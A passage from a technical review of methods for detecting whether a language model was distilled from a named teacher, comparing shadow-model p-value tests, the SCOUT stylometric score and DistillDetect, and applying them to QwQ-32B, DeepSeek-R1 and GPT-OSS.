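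### Why 0.02 can be more useful than 10<sup>−121</sup>

With 50 independent shadow models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, however extreme the suspect's score. Rawat and colleagues report a far smaller p-value, 3.9 × 10<sup>−121</sup>, for some of their students, but their calculation relies on the unrealistic assumption that an undistilled student would rank the candidates at random.

The 0.02 comes from comparing the suspect with 50 models that never trained on the teacher's text. If the suspect had been made the same way, it would have had a one in 51 chance of scoring highest. An accusation of distillation should rest on this type of probability because it reflects how models vary when they aren't distilled from the teacher.

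Ranking also keeps the p-value valid when the score is flawed. Λ treats the questions as independent and the signals as normally distributed, and both assumptions may be wrong. But any error affects the shadows' scores as well as the suspect's, so an innocent suspect made the same way as the shadows still has about one chance in 51 of coming first. A badly designed score would miss more distilled students, but it would not cause more false accusations.

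The number of independent shadows still limits the precision of the result. If none of 50 independent shadows reaches the suspect's score, the true proportion of such models that would reach it could be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The auditor needs 99 independent shadows to get a p-value of 0.01, and 999 to get 0.001. The distilled shadows don't affect this limit, since they only help define the score. An auditor with a fixed budget could therefore train fewer distilled shadows and more independent ones.

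The watermark test of Chang and colleagues has the same limit of 1/(*M* + 1), but its real key and decoys come from the same random process. Chen and Du's suspect is not a random draw from the auditor's shadow models, so they have to assume that an innocent suspect would resemble those models.

### This teacher, or any teacher that reasons?

The independent shadows cover only the case where an innocent developer trained on reference answers. A developer accused of distilling from one model may instead have distilled from another that also writes out its reasoning. None of the 100 shadows was trained that way, so the experiment can't show whether the test would clear such a student.

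It might not, because the two groups may also differ in whether they were trained to write long solutions, not only in whether they saw this teacher's text. Chen and Du don't say how much working the reference answers contain. If the answers are short, fine-tuning on them would teach the independent shadows to stop writing out their reasoning, and they would then predict any model's reasoning less well. An ordinary assistant that had never seen these questions might outscore all 50 because it still explains its steps.

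The entropy results add to this concern. Entropy measures how confident a model's predictions are on the teacher's text, whether or not they match the teacher's next token. Training on another model's reasoning might also raise this confidence, yet entropy separated the groups as well as the other signals did.

The p-value also compares the suspect only with the independent shadows. Suppose the independent shadows have Λ between −170 and −130, the distilled shadows have Λ between 130 and 170, and a student of some other reasoning model scores −20. The negative total means its values fit the independent group better than the distilled one, but it still scores higher than every independent shadow and so gets the minimum p-value of 0.02. Students that learned from paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning did score between the two groups, and the test still flagged them. A student of another teacher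 might also score in that range.

Rawat and colleagues' detection test made this kind of error for some students whose true teacher was not on the list. In Chen and Du's design, the auditor could address this by adding a group of shadows for each plausible alternative teacher, trained on that teacher's answers to the same questions. The auditor would rank the suspect within each group and report the largest p-value. If none of the 50 reference-answer shadows reached the suspect's score but six of 50 shadows taught by another model did, the reported p-value would be 7/51, or 0.14, and the test would not support the claim that the suspect was distilled from the named teacher.

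Chen and Du rule out a narrower explanation, that the result comes from formatting differences between model families, such as the use of spaces. When they repeated the test with a Qwen student in place of the Llama one, the groups were even further apart. But with either student, only the distilled shadow models were trained on the teacher's style of reasoning, so the larger gap doesn't help to distinguish this teacher from others.

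### What the suspect must share with the shadows

Chen and Du assume that the auditor has the logged training questions, so the suspect's developer must already be known to have queried the teacher. The remaining innocent explanation is that the developer used the replies for something else, such as comparing products, and trained on answers from elsewhere. But in that case the suspect may not have been trained on the logged questions at all, whereas the independent shadows were.

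They also assume that the suspect was trained by the same procedure as the shadows. In the experiment it was, with the same base model and fine-tuning method. A real auditor would have to guess the number of training passes, the learning rate and whatever other data the developer mixed in. Wrong guesses matter more when the shadows' scores vary little, because even a small shift caused by a different procedure could then place an innocent suspect above all of them. Adding more shadows trained the same way as the others would then lower the p-value and make the false accusation look stronger.

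Varying the learning rate, data mixture and training length across the shadow models could reduce this risk. Their scores would spread out, so the test would miss more distilled students, but the p-value would account for more of the ways a developer might have trained a model without the teacher.

The main results come from one teacher and students trained from one base model. Chang and colleagues tested their watermark detector on 1,200 distilled students, and the models they studied included 24 architectures. The shadow test must be tried on a similar range of students before anyone can say how often it works.

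### Other methods that use shadow models

*Distillation Lineage Inspector* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests for a named teacher. According to Jang and colleagues, it requires the auditor to distil shadow students and train an auditing model, even in its text-only setting, which doesn't need token probabilities. A trained auditing model also depends heavily on its examples. If all the undistilled models among them had learned from reference answers, it could learn to recognise reasoning in general instead of the named teacher.

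An earlier method for images dealt with this problem more directly. In *Training Data Provenance Verification*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether an image classifier had been trained on pictures from a particular text-to-image model. In their tests, the classifiers that had not been trained on that model's pictures included some trained on pictures from three other generators and some trained on real photographs.

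The method, TrainProVe, is based on the idea that classifiers trained on the same generator's pictures should do about equally well on more of them. The auditor trains a single shadow classifier on the named generator's pictures, then gives the shadow and the suspect new pictures from that generator in batches. If the suspect's average accuracy is unusually low compared with the shadow's accuracies on individual batches, the auditor concludes that the suspect was not trained on the generator's pictures.

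On CIFAR-10, TrainProVe was right in 99.7 percent of cases. All four errors were classifiers trained on real photographs that it wrongly flagged, so it never confused one generator with another. On ImageNet-100, which has larger and more varied pictures, accuracy was 78.6 percent. A test that never flagged any classifier would have scored 80 percent, because four-fifths of them had not been trained on the suspected generator's images. The reported averages imply that TrainProVe wrongly flagged about one in five of these classifiers and missed about one in four of those that had been trained on the generator's images.

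TrainProVe's null hypothesis is that the suspect used the generator's pictures, and it judges the suspect guilty unless the test rejects that hypothesis. A low p-value is therefore evidence of innocence, whereas in Chen and Du's test it is evidence of distillation. If the shadow's accuracy varies a lot between batches, an innocent suspect becomes harder to clear. Because TrainProVe uses only one shadow, it also cannot measure how much independently trained classifiers differ.

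*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses shadow models to reveal features that the auditor can't observe directly. It compares mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, by the routes that tokens take. When the auditor can't see inside the teacher or the student, the method trains a 16-billion-parameter shadow model on each one's text and compares the two shadows. In its fully black-box test, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and small OLMoE models as the students, it classified students correctly in every task set. Unlike Chen and Du's independent shadows, these shadows don't measure how much students vary when they weren't distilled from the teacher.

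### The cost for a frontier-sized student

Chen and Du acknowledge that training a pool of shadows may be too expensive for frontier models. Each of their shadows had about 3 billion parameters and learned from 250 answers. The smallest campaign that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 involved over 150,000 exchanges, or 600 times as many. If the student also used 100 times as many parameters per token, each shadow would need about 60,000 times as much computation, assuming answers of the same length and the same number of training passes. The auditor would need 50 such shadows not distilled from the teacher to reach a p-value of 0.02, and 999 to reach 0.001. Any distilled shadows would be additional.

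Even with enough money, the auditor needs the student model from before distillation, and for a closed commercial system only the developer has that. The student's later training may also include reinforcement learning with private data and rewards, which an outsider can't reproduce. The developer could train the best comparison models, but it is the party under suspicion.

Training smaller shadows would take less compute. Xie and colleagues found that replacing their small shadow classifier with either of two other architectures hardly changed TrainProVe's results. But TrainProVe compares accuracies, which are on the same scale for any classifier. Chen and Du compare how well models predict text, and a large model usually does this better than a small one whether or not it was distilled. A frontier model that was not distilled from the teacher would probably still outscore every 3-billion-parameter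 shadow. An auditor might correct for this by subtracting the score each model had before fine-tuning, but that again requires the student's earlier checkpoint.

Chen and Du's method also needs a new set of shadows for each suspect with a different base model or a different set of logged questions. Chang and colleagues generate teacher text under the real key and the decoys once, and can then test many suspects against it. In the image test on ImageNet-100, Xie and colleagues needed 35.1 hours on one consumer graphics card, of which 33.6 went on generating pictures and 0.1 on training the shadow. A small image classifier takes far less compute to train than a language model, so these times are a poor guide to how much compute an audit of a frontier system would need.

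An auditor can avoid training comparison models by using existing ones. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses them to test whether one model was derived from another by fine-tuning. It compares the similarity of the two models' outputs with a baseline from unrelated models. On two benchmarks with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the derivations it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. The largest models had 4 billion parameters. In a test for distillation, a baseline of existing models would include more of the variety among real developers than 50 models trained with the same recipe, but the auditor could seldom be sure that a published model had never learned from the named teacher.

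## Using the other candidate teachers as the baseline

An auditor with a list of candidate teachers can use each candidate as a baseline for the others. SCOUT, a method by Jang and colleagues, does this by measuring how far the student's writing is from one candidate's usual style, and how far the other candidates' writing is from that same style. If the student's writing is much closer than theirs, that candidate may have been its teacher. The auditor needs only current text from the student and the candidates, and doesn't have to train anything.

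### From grammatical tags to a score

SCOUT uses part-of-speech patterns, as Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier did. The auditor sends the same *N* prompts to the student and to every candidate, keeps the first 2,000 characters of each response, and tags every word and symbol. SCOUT then counts each sequence of three, four or five tags. Formatting stays in the text, so the patterns reflect Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's headings ("## Step 1") as well as Qwen-3-8B's recurring phrase "let me try".

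The next step is to average these counts over all of a candidate's responses, which gives the candidate's profile. If φ(*y*) is the list of pattern counts in a response *y*, the profile of candidate *T<sub>k</sub>* is

$$\Phi(T_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi\big(T_k(x_i)\big)$$

SCOUT then removes patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. For each pattern, it divides the standard deviation of the pattern's share across the profiles by its mean share. It then discards the 15 percent of patterns with the lowest ratios. A pattern that makes up 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 percent of three profiles has a ratio of 0.08. One that makes up 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 percent has a ratio of 1.06 and is much more useful for telling the candidates apart.

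With the remaining patterns, the distance between model *M*'s response to prompt *i* and a candidate's profile is

$$\delta_i(M,T_k) = 1-\cos\big(\phi(M(x_i)),\,\Phi(T_k)\big)$$

The distance for each prompt is 0 if the response and the profile contain the patterns in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no patterns in common. The raw distance is the average over all prompts.

A candidate with a very ordinary style will be fairly close to everyone, so raw distances favour it. To correct for this, SCOUT treats each of the other candidates as if it were the suspect and measures its distance from the same profile. For *K* candidates, this gives an average for each prompt and one standard deviation over all prompts:

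$$\mu_i(T_k)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}\delta_i(T_j,T_k),\qquad \sigma(T_k)=\mathrm{std}\big\{\delta_i(T_j,T_k): j\ne k,\ 1\le i\le N\big\}$$

The final score subtracts the average (centring) and divides by the standard deviation (scaling):

$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T_k)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S,T_k)-\mu_i(T_k)\big]$$

A negative *Z* means the student is closer to the candidate than the other candidates usually are. SCOUT picks the candidate with the lowest *Z*, but abstains if the gap between the two lowest scores is below a threshold. The auditor sets this threshold using students whose teachers are known.

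Suppose the candidate teachers are A, B and C, and the student learned from A. B and C write alike, with a distance of 0.30 between them, and both are 0.60 from A.

| Candidate | Student's raw distance | Other candidates' average | Standard deviation | After centring | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −2.5 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.4 |

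B ranks first by raw distance and, narrowly, after centring alone. But the student's closeness to B is unremarkable, because C is almost as close to B as the student is. The student is much closer to A than either B or C is, and scaling takes this into account. SCOUT therefore selects A, with a gap of 1.5.

### Speaker verification and Burrows's Delta

The same correction has a long history in speaker verification, where a system checks whether a recording comes from an enrolled speaker. Some voices resemble many others, so the same similarity score can be stronger evidence for one speaker than for another. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) describes the standard remedy, Z-norm. It scores the enrolled speaker's recordings against those of a group of other speakers, called a cohort, then subtracts the mean of these scores from the test recording's score and divides the result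 by their standard deviation. SCOUT does the same, with the candidate teacher as the enrolled speaker and the other candidates as the cohort.

The choice of cohort affects what the correction removes. With an external cohort, the mean measures how much a speaker resembles a broad, independent population of impostors, which is what normalisation is meant to remove. If the cohort is the other enrolled speakers, the mean only measures how much the enrolled speakers resemble one another. SCOUT's baseline is of the second kind, while the one Ko and colleagues built for ATLAS is external. *Speaker background models for connected digit password speaker verification* (1996) called constructing good cohorts an important problem. Jang and colleagues likewise leave open how an outside auditor should choose the candidate pool.

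SCOUT's other forebear is Delta, a measure that John Burrows proposed in 2002 for identifying the authors of literary texts. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) describes how it works. The analyst takes the *m* most frequent words, usually between 50 and 500, and standardises each word's frequency using its mean and standard deviation across the corpus. The distance between a disputed text *Q* and author *A<sub>j</sub>* is then

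$$\Delta(Q,A_j)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|z_{iQ}-z_{iA_j}\big|$$

and the author with the lowest value is the most likely. Delta standardises the words before measuring the distance, which stops the commonest words from dominating it. SCOUT measures the distance first and then standardises the result, which stops a candidate from winning merely because its style is ordinary.

### Twelve descendants of R1's students

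Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on the twelve published models that other developers had made from two of DeepSeek-R1's students. They used 200 prompts from each of four sets, two of mathematics problems (OpenMathInstruct and s1) and two of conversational requests (OASST1 and Dolly). Each method had to choose one of ten candidate teachers. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method assigned to R1.

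| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Raw distance, same patterns | 12 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge of style | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge of style | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

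SCOUT's advantage is in conversation, where all the other methods mostly chose the wrong teacher. The correction for the other candidates explains the difference, because without it the raw distance failed on the same patterns. Centring alone got all twelve right on both conversational sets, and scaling added almost nothing.

A shortage of text doesn't explain DistillDetect's failure in conversation. When Jang and colleagues drew random sets of five Dolly prompts, its mean rule identified the correct teacher for all twelve models in 14 percent of draws. With 50 prompts, it did so in fewer than 1 percent. Since adding prompts lowered this rate, the rule must consistently favour the wrong candidate for some of the models.

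On mathematics, SCOUT was right for all twelve models in 40 percent of draws of five OpenMathInstruct prompts. To reach 98 percent, it needed 50 OpenMathInstruct prompts or 20 s1 prompts. Given a suitable checkpoint, DistillDetect needs fewer OpenMathInstruct prompts than SCOUT but more s1 prompts.

All twelve models have the same teacher, so a method that always returned R1 would get a perfect score. The only safeguard against this is the two control models, which are the Qwen2.5-Math base models from before the distillation. SCOUT assigned neither of them to R1 on any of the four sets. The methods had to return a candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether they could abstain.

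The result for OASST1 also depends on how many shared patterns SCOUT removes. SCOUT assigned all twelve models to R1 when it removed 10 or 15 percent of the patterns, but only five at 5 percent and one at 25 percent. In the mathematics results, the count stayed at twelve at every setting tried.

### What later training does to a teacher's style

Ten of the twelve descendants had undergone reinforcement learning or self-play without any more text from R1, so R1's style must have survived that training. Jang and colleagues looked for the same persistence in 13 series of published checkpoints with five different teachers. One of these was OLMo 3, an open model that learned from R1's reasoning before going through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint *S*, they calculated how far the known teacher's score was below the other candidates' scores on average, and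 how much this gap had grown since before distillation:

$$G_T(S)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{T'\ne T}\big[Z(S,T')-Z(S,T)\big],\qquad \Delta G_T=G_T(S)-G_T(S_0)$$

The gap was larger after distillation than before in all 68 measurements, 42 of which came from checkpoints with further training. That further training didn't always widen the gap more. Of the twelve descendants of R1's students, seven had a larger gap than their distilled parent on OpenMathInstruct prompts, and three did on s1.

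These results are weaker evidence than correctly identifying the teacher. The calculation uses the teacher's identity and the model from before distillation, and its result can be positive even when the teacher doesn't rank first. All 13 series involved a teacher, so they can't show how often ordinary instruction training would produce the same increase.

Another case was Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its training data included answers from both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The gap grew for both teachers and remained above its original level in four later versions of the model. The gap can therefore indicate more than one teacher, although SCOUT returns only one.

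Fine-tuning a student on a different teacher's answers can change which teacher SCOUT names. Jang and colleagues took 18 students of known teachers and trained each again, separately, on 800 answers from each of two other teachers, making 36 new models. SCOUT named the new teacher for 16 of the 36 after 5 percent of this second round, for 29 after 10 percent, and for all of them from 25 percent onwards. It never switched to another teacher for the 18 students that received more text from their original teacher.

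To check whether the earlier teacher could still be detected, Jang and colleagues took the 18 twice-taught students on which they had also tried DistillDetect and removed the later teacher from the candidate pool. SCOUT identified the earlier teacher for all 18 students after 2 percent of the second round, for 15 after 5 percent, and for only six by the end, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

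Reinforcement learning usually rewards correct answers and puts little direct pressure on phrasing, while fine-tuning on another model's text changes the phrasing directly. This may be why the teacher's style survives reinforcement learning but not fine-tuning on another model's text. It also suggests that a developer could hide a teacher by fine-tuning the student on a second teacher's text. When the second teacher was at least as strong as the first, the students' median accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks. When the second teacher was weaker, it fell by 10.5 points on one and 13.6 on the other. A developer with access to a stronger second teacher could therefore hide the first without making the model worse at mathematics.

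Jang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method based only on a model's current output. Suppose an auditor has to decide between two equally likely training histories, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>. If TV is the total variation distance between the outputs they produce, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of possible outputs, then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P_{h_1},P_{h_2})}{2}$$

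At a distance of 0.2, no such method can be right more than 60 percent of the time. If the outputs have the same distribution, the auditor can do no better than guess.

### Detection in controlled students

To test abstention, Jang and colleagues trained their own students and ran each test with and without the true teacher on the list of candidates. They followed DistillDetect's design for 19 mathematics students and added 19 students trained on conversational answers. They also used DistillDetect's detection rule and its two kinds of threshold, one for unseen students and one for unseen teachers.

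| Method | Students detected | Accuracy, unseen student | Accuracy, unseen teacher | False detections, unseen student | False detections, unseen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | | |
| SCOUT | 18/19 | 74/76 | 58/76 | 0/19 | 0/19 |
| Raw distance | 17/19 | 73/76 | 68/76 | 0/19 | 0/19 |
| DistillDetect | 11/19 | 57/76 | 43/76 | 3/19 | 10/19 |
| *Conversation* | | | | | |
| SCOUT | 15/19 | 68/76 | 69/76 | 0/19 | 0/19 |
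| Raw distance | 12/19 | 61/76 | 65/76 | 2/19 | 2/19 |
| DistillDetect | 13/19 | 54/76 | 38/76 | 5/19 | 12/19 |

SCOUT detected more students than DistillDetect in both groups and made no false detections. However, the DistillDetect results come from Jang and colleagues' own reruns, and they are less favourable to it than those in the original paper. In a mathematics experiment of the same design, Rawat and colleagues reported 13 detections, with no false ones for unseen students and five for unseen teachers. Jang and colleagues trained new students and let most teachers write up to 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048, which may explain some of the difference. SCOUT detected more mathematics students than DistillDetect did in either set of results, but it has no advantage in false detections for unseen students if we use the original figures.

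For mathematics, SCOUT's accuracy fell from 97 percent with unseen students to 76 percent with unseen teachers. The raw distance did better with unseen teachers, at 89 percent. Centring seems to have caused the drop, since accuracy was already down to 75 percent with centring alone, before scaling. A correction that helps rank the candidates can evidently make it harder to set one threshold for all teachers. For conversation, accuracy did not drop. It was 89 percent with unseen students and 91 percent with unseen teachers.

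Requiring both prompt sets to agree also helped prevent false detections. With an unseen mathematics teacher removed from the list, at least one student had a highly significant gap in favour of a wrong candidate on one set of prompts (corrected p-value of about 10<sup>−6</sup>). SCOUT still abstained because the two sets didn't both support the same candidate. As in DistillDetect's evaluation, all the students had been distilled.

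The results also depend on how many shared patterns are removed. At 25 percent instead of the usual 15, SCOUT made false detections for 13 of the 19 mathematics students with the unseen-student threshold, and for all 19 with the unseen-teacher threshold. Jang and colleagues tried seven settings on these students and on another group of 21 larger ones. Only 10 and 15 percent avoided false detections in all three groups. They describe this as a stable region, but it is narrow, and applying the 15 percent setting to new students and new teachers would be a more convincing test.

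Other checks were more reassuring. The teachers had used different randomness settings, which might have left recognisable traces in their answers. When Jang and colleagues regenerated all the training answers with the same settings, each of the 19 new mathematics students still moved closer to its own teacher than to any other candidate. Response length didn't explain the results either. A method that compared only the number of characters identified every student of GPT-OSS-120B but none of Qwen-3-8B's.

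Much of the signal is in the first few sentences. On average, the gap in favour of the true teacher grew more when SCOUT used only the first 500 characters of each response than when it used the first 2,000. A developer could easily find and rewrite openings such as "Okay, let me try" in the training data, which might weaken the evidence considerably.

### What the other candidates can't correct for

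SCOUT's correction for a candidate is the same whichever student the auditor is testing. Jang and colleagues show what this leaves out by dividing the distance between student *S* and candidate *k* into three parts:

$$d(S,k) = t(S,k) + a(S,k) + b(k)$$

The first part, *t*, is the effect of distillation. The second, *a*, is any other affinity between this student and this candidate. In general, no correction based only on the candidates can remove it. The third, *b*, is the candidate's general tendency to be close to or far from other models, and SCOUT can remove it.

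Suppose a student's style is closer to one candidate's because both come from the same base model. The other candidates don't come from that model, so their distances don't measure this effect. The student could then get a low score for that candidate without having learned from its answers. DistillDetect can discount this resemblance because the earlier checkpoint shares it.

A low *Z* means only that the student is unusually close to a candidate compared with the rest of the pool. An auditor can't look it up in a table of the normal distribution, because the standard deviation in the formula describes single responses, while the student's score is an average over many. With four candidates and 200 prompts, the standard deviation is calculated from 600 distances, but these come from only three models, and adding prompts doesn't change that number.

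The verdict also depends on which other candidates are on the list. In the example above, SCOUT correctly picked A. If the auditor leaves C out and the distances stay the same, B no longer has a close neighbour. The average for B rises from 0.45 to 0.60, and its standard deviation might fall from 0.17 to 0.08. The student's *Z* for B then becomes −4.0, below the −2.5 for A, and SCOUT picks B even though the student and the two leading candidates haven't changed.

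### Close relatives and the test of one named teacher

This dependence becomes a problem when the pool contains close relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues added R1's other students to the pool in the test that DistillDetect passed for six of seven published students. SCOUT's correct identifications then fell from seven to one, as did those of the raw and centred distances.

There are two reasons to expect this. First, two students of R1 may write more like each other than like R1, especially if they are similar in size and come from the same base model. Second, relatives in the pool lower the average distance from R1's profile, so the suspect's closeness to R1 looks less unusual. The raw distance failed just as badly, which suggests the first reason is enough on its own.

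Leaving out the relatives restores the correct answer for these seven models, but only because the auditor already knows that R1 was the teacher. If a suspect had learned from one of R1's students, a pool without that student could lead SCOUT to name R1. From current text alone, it is safer to claim that the student resembles the R1 family than that R1 itself supplied the training data.

SCOUT is therefore closer to choosing from a fixed set of candidates than to testing one named teacher. It improves on a simple classifier by correcting for candidates with ordinary styles and abstaining when the top two scores are too close. But its score for a named teacher is meaningful only relative to the candidate pool, and SCOUT doesn't give the probability that an undistilled student would score as low.

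An auditor could get that probability by using *Z* as the score in a test with a separate comparison group. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) proves a related result for speaker and face verification. The usual cohort-normalised scores have no guarantee about false acceptances, but some gain one if the analyst sets the threshold on separate cases that are statistically interchangeable with the new ones. For SCOUT, the auditor would keep the pool fixed, calculate *Z* for the named teacher on a group of models that never learned from it, and rank the suspect's *Z* among theirs.

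The comparison would take much less compute than training shadow models, because SCOUT needs only text from models that already exist. Reaching a p-value of 0.01 would require 99 such models, which means collecting 19,800 responses at 200 prompts per model. Finding enough suitable models would be harder than collecting the responses.

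## Applying the tests to models with undisclosed training

Besides the students with known teachers, Rawat and colleagues tested DistillDetect on models whose developers have not fully disclosed how they trained them: QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team; DeepSeek-R1; and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The candidates were the ten teachers from the test on published students, excluding the student itself and its close variants. The cases differ most in the quality of the checkpoint, which was a close predecessor for QwQ-32B and a model from 2019 for GPT-OSS.

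### QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1

The checkpoint for QwQ-32B was QwQ-32B-Preview. R1 scored highest on both sets of mathematics prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. R1 was also released in January 2025, between the preview (November 2024) and QwQ-32B (March 2025). Rawat and colleagues say this raises the possibility that Qwen trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs after releasing the preview. They show R1's lead in a plot but don't report whether it passed their detection test.

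This is the most persuasive of the three cases because the checkpoint is close to the student. The preview already wrote long reasoning traces, so the subtraction removes much of what reasoning models have in common. The subtraction also helps show which model influenced the other. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on the preview's text, the preview would already predict R1's answers well, and the subtraction would cancel most of that resemblance.

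The main rival explanation is that Qwen gave QwQ-32B more practice at long reasoning, for instance through reinforcement learning, without using R1's text. The candidate pool is poorly suited to testing this. Only four of the candidates were publicly available before QwQ-32B: R1, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An auditor could collect the full reasoning of only one of these, R1. Practice at long reasoning from any source would probably improve QwQ-32B's predictions of R1's text more than its predictions of the other three models' text.

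A candidate teacher released after the student provides a partial check, because the student can't have learned from it. GPT-OSS-120B, which also reveals its reasoning, came out five months after QwQ-32B. R1 scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B. But GPT-OSS-120B's responses to the s1 prompts averaged 1,800 words, compared with 5,086 for R1 and 4,701 for QwQ-32B-Preview, so R1's long traces were closer to Qwen's own style from the start.

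A better control would be a model trained from the preview, or from a similar reasoning model, using reinforcement learning and no text from R1. If R1's lead were just as large for that model, the QwQ-32B result would be much weaker evidence of distillation from R1.

R1's style could also have reached QwQ-32B indirectly. Other developers published collections of R1's answers, such as the one used to train s1.1-32B, and DeepSeek published several models distilled from R1. Qwen could have used any of these without prompting R1 itself. The pool also contained no other Qwen reasoning model, so the test couldn't identify one of Qwen's own models as the teacher.

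### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

For DeepSeek-R1, the checkpoint Rawat and colleagues used was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a base model that DeepSeek had released a year earlier. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, and Rawat and colleagues say R1 may have been influenced by either model or learned from its outputs. Both were available before R1, so the dates don't rule out either one.

The checkpoint is much less suitable in this case. DeepSeek-MoE-16B has 16 billion parameters and R1 has 671 billion. DeepSeek also developed two new generations of base model between them, and the score includes the effects of that work. In the experiment with Llama students, using a base model as the checkpoint was enough to reduce the identification rate for one teacher from 100 percent to zero.

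A high score for QwQ-32B-Preview is unsurprising because DeepSeek-MoE-16B had no training in long reasoning. Almost any later reasoning model would predict QwQ-32B-Preview's traces far better than DeepSeek-MoE-16B does.

The result for o1 is more striking because OpenAI hides o1's original reasoning, and missing reasoning would normally lower a teacher's score. But o1's text contains many unusual symbols, which an old and fairly small model may predict badly, so R1 could gain a lot on this text just by handling the symbols better.

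DeepSeek-V3-Base is a closer checkpoint, because DeepSeek trained R1 from it and has published its weights. Comparing R1 with V3-Base would isolate what R1 learned in its own training, and comparing V3-Base with DeepSeek-MoE-16B would show what had changed before that. DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledges that its base model's web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. If o1's high score came mostly from changes before R1's own training, it would be easier to reconcile with DeepSeek's account.

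### GPT-OSS without a suitable checkpoint

OpenAI has published no close predecessor of GPT-OSS, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They warn that it is unlikely to be reliable and include the case mainly to show how the method behaves without an appropriate checkpoint.

R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers for GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues point out that o1 may have influenced both models and is itself a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. OpenAI owns o1, so training GPT-OSS on its output would be ordinary in-house distillation. Although the ranking alone would suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on a Chinese competitor's output, they don't draw that conclusion.

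However, o1 ranked low. Rawat and colleagues say this doesn't rule it out as a teacher, because the auditor can't collect its original reasoning. That is reasonable if hidden reasoning tends to lower a teacher's score, but it also means that no ranking could have ruled o1 out, even though a high one would have counted as evidence of its influence.

GPT-2 XL also has practical limitations as a baseline. It can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, while Rawat and colleagues truncated the teachers' answers at 2,048. It also splits text into tokens differently from GPT-OSS, so the two models' average losses are not in the same units. And because GPT-2 XL predates reasoning models, the ranking probably reflects how much easier each candidate's text has become to predict since 2019.

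### How the checkpoint changes the o1 character gap

Rawat and colleagues also used their check for unusual characters with o1 as the teacher. The gap Δ is how much more the student has improved on o1's original text than on a copy with the Unicode symbols replaced by codes. Δ was far larger for models with undisclosed training than for students known to have learned from o1.

| Model | Checkpoint | Gap |
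|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's answers | Same model before training | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine control models | Earlier generation | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-2 XL | 0.510 |

R1's gap is almost 13 times the largest gap among the students trained on o1. That might suggest overwhelming evidence, but the formula shows another way to get a large number. For any model *M*, let *c<sub>M</sub>* be its loss on the original text minus its loss on the coded text. Rearranging the definition of the gap gives

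$$\Delta(S,R) = c_R - c_S$$

where *S* is the student and *R* is the checkpoint. The gap can be large because the student predicts the symbols unusually well or because the checkpoint predicts them unusually badly.

The GPT-OSS results show how much the second possibility matters. The formula implies that the gaps between successive models add up:

$$\underbrace{0.321}_{\text{120B against 20B}} + \underbrace{0.510}_{\text{20B against GPT-2 XL}} = \underbrace{0.831}_{\text{120B against GPT-2 XL}}$$

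Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with GPT-2 XL as the checkpoint would add 0.510 to any student's gap, whether or not the student was trained on o1's text. That increase is about seven times the largest gap among the students trained on o1.

Even the smaller figure of 0.321 is hard to interpret. OpenAI released the two GPT-OSS models together, so if both learned from o1 in the same way, the gap between them should be close to zero. The larger model may have learned more of o1's style, or it may just be better at predicting rare symbols.

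The large gaps could still be partly due to o1. The four students trained on only 1,000 of its answers, and a model trained on far more might have a much larger gap. An auditor could check this without training any models by measuring a control such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against DeepSeek-MoE-16B. If that gap were also around 0.9, R1's result would provide no evidence of o1's influence. If it were close to zero, an old checkpoint could no longer explain R1's gap.

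The p-value for R1's gap, 8.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, doesn't rule out a poor checkpoint as the cause, because a poor checkpoint would also produce a positive gap on nearly every question.

### Several teachers for one student

DistillDetect assumes that at most one candidate taught the student, but the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation allegedly used many teachers. The 2026 NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* lists 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3, and 18 that Moonshot allegedly used.

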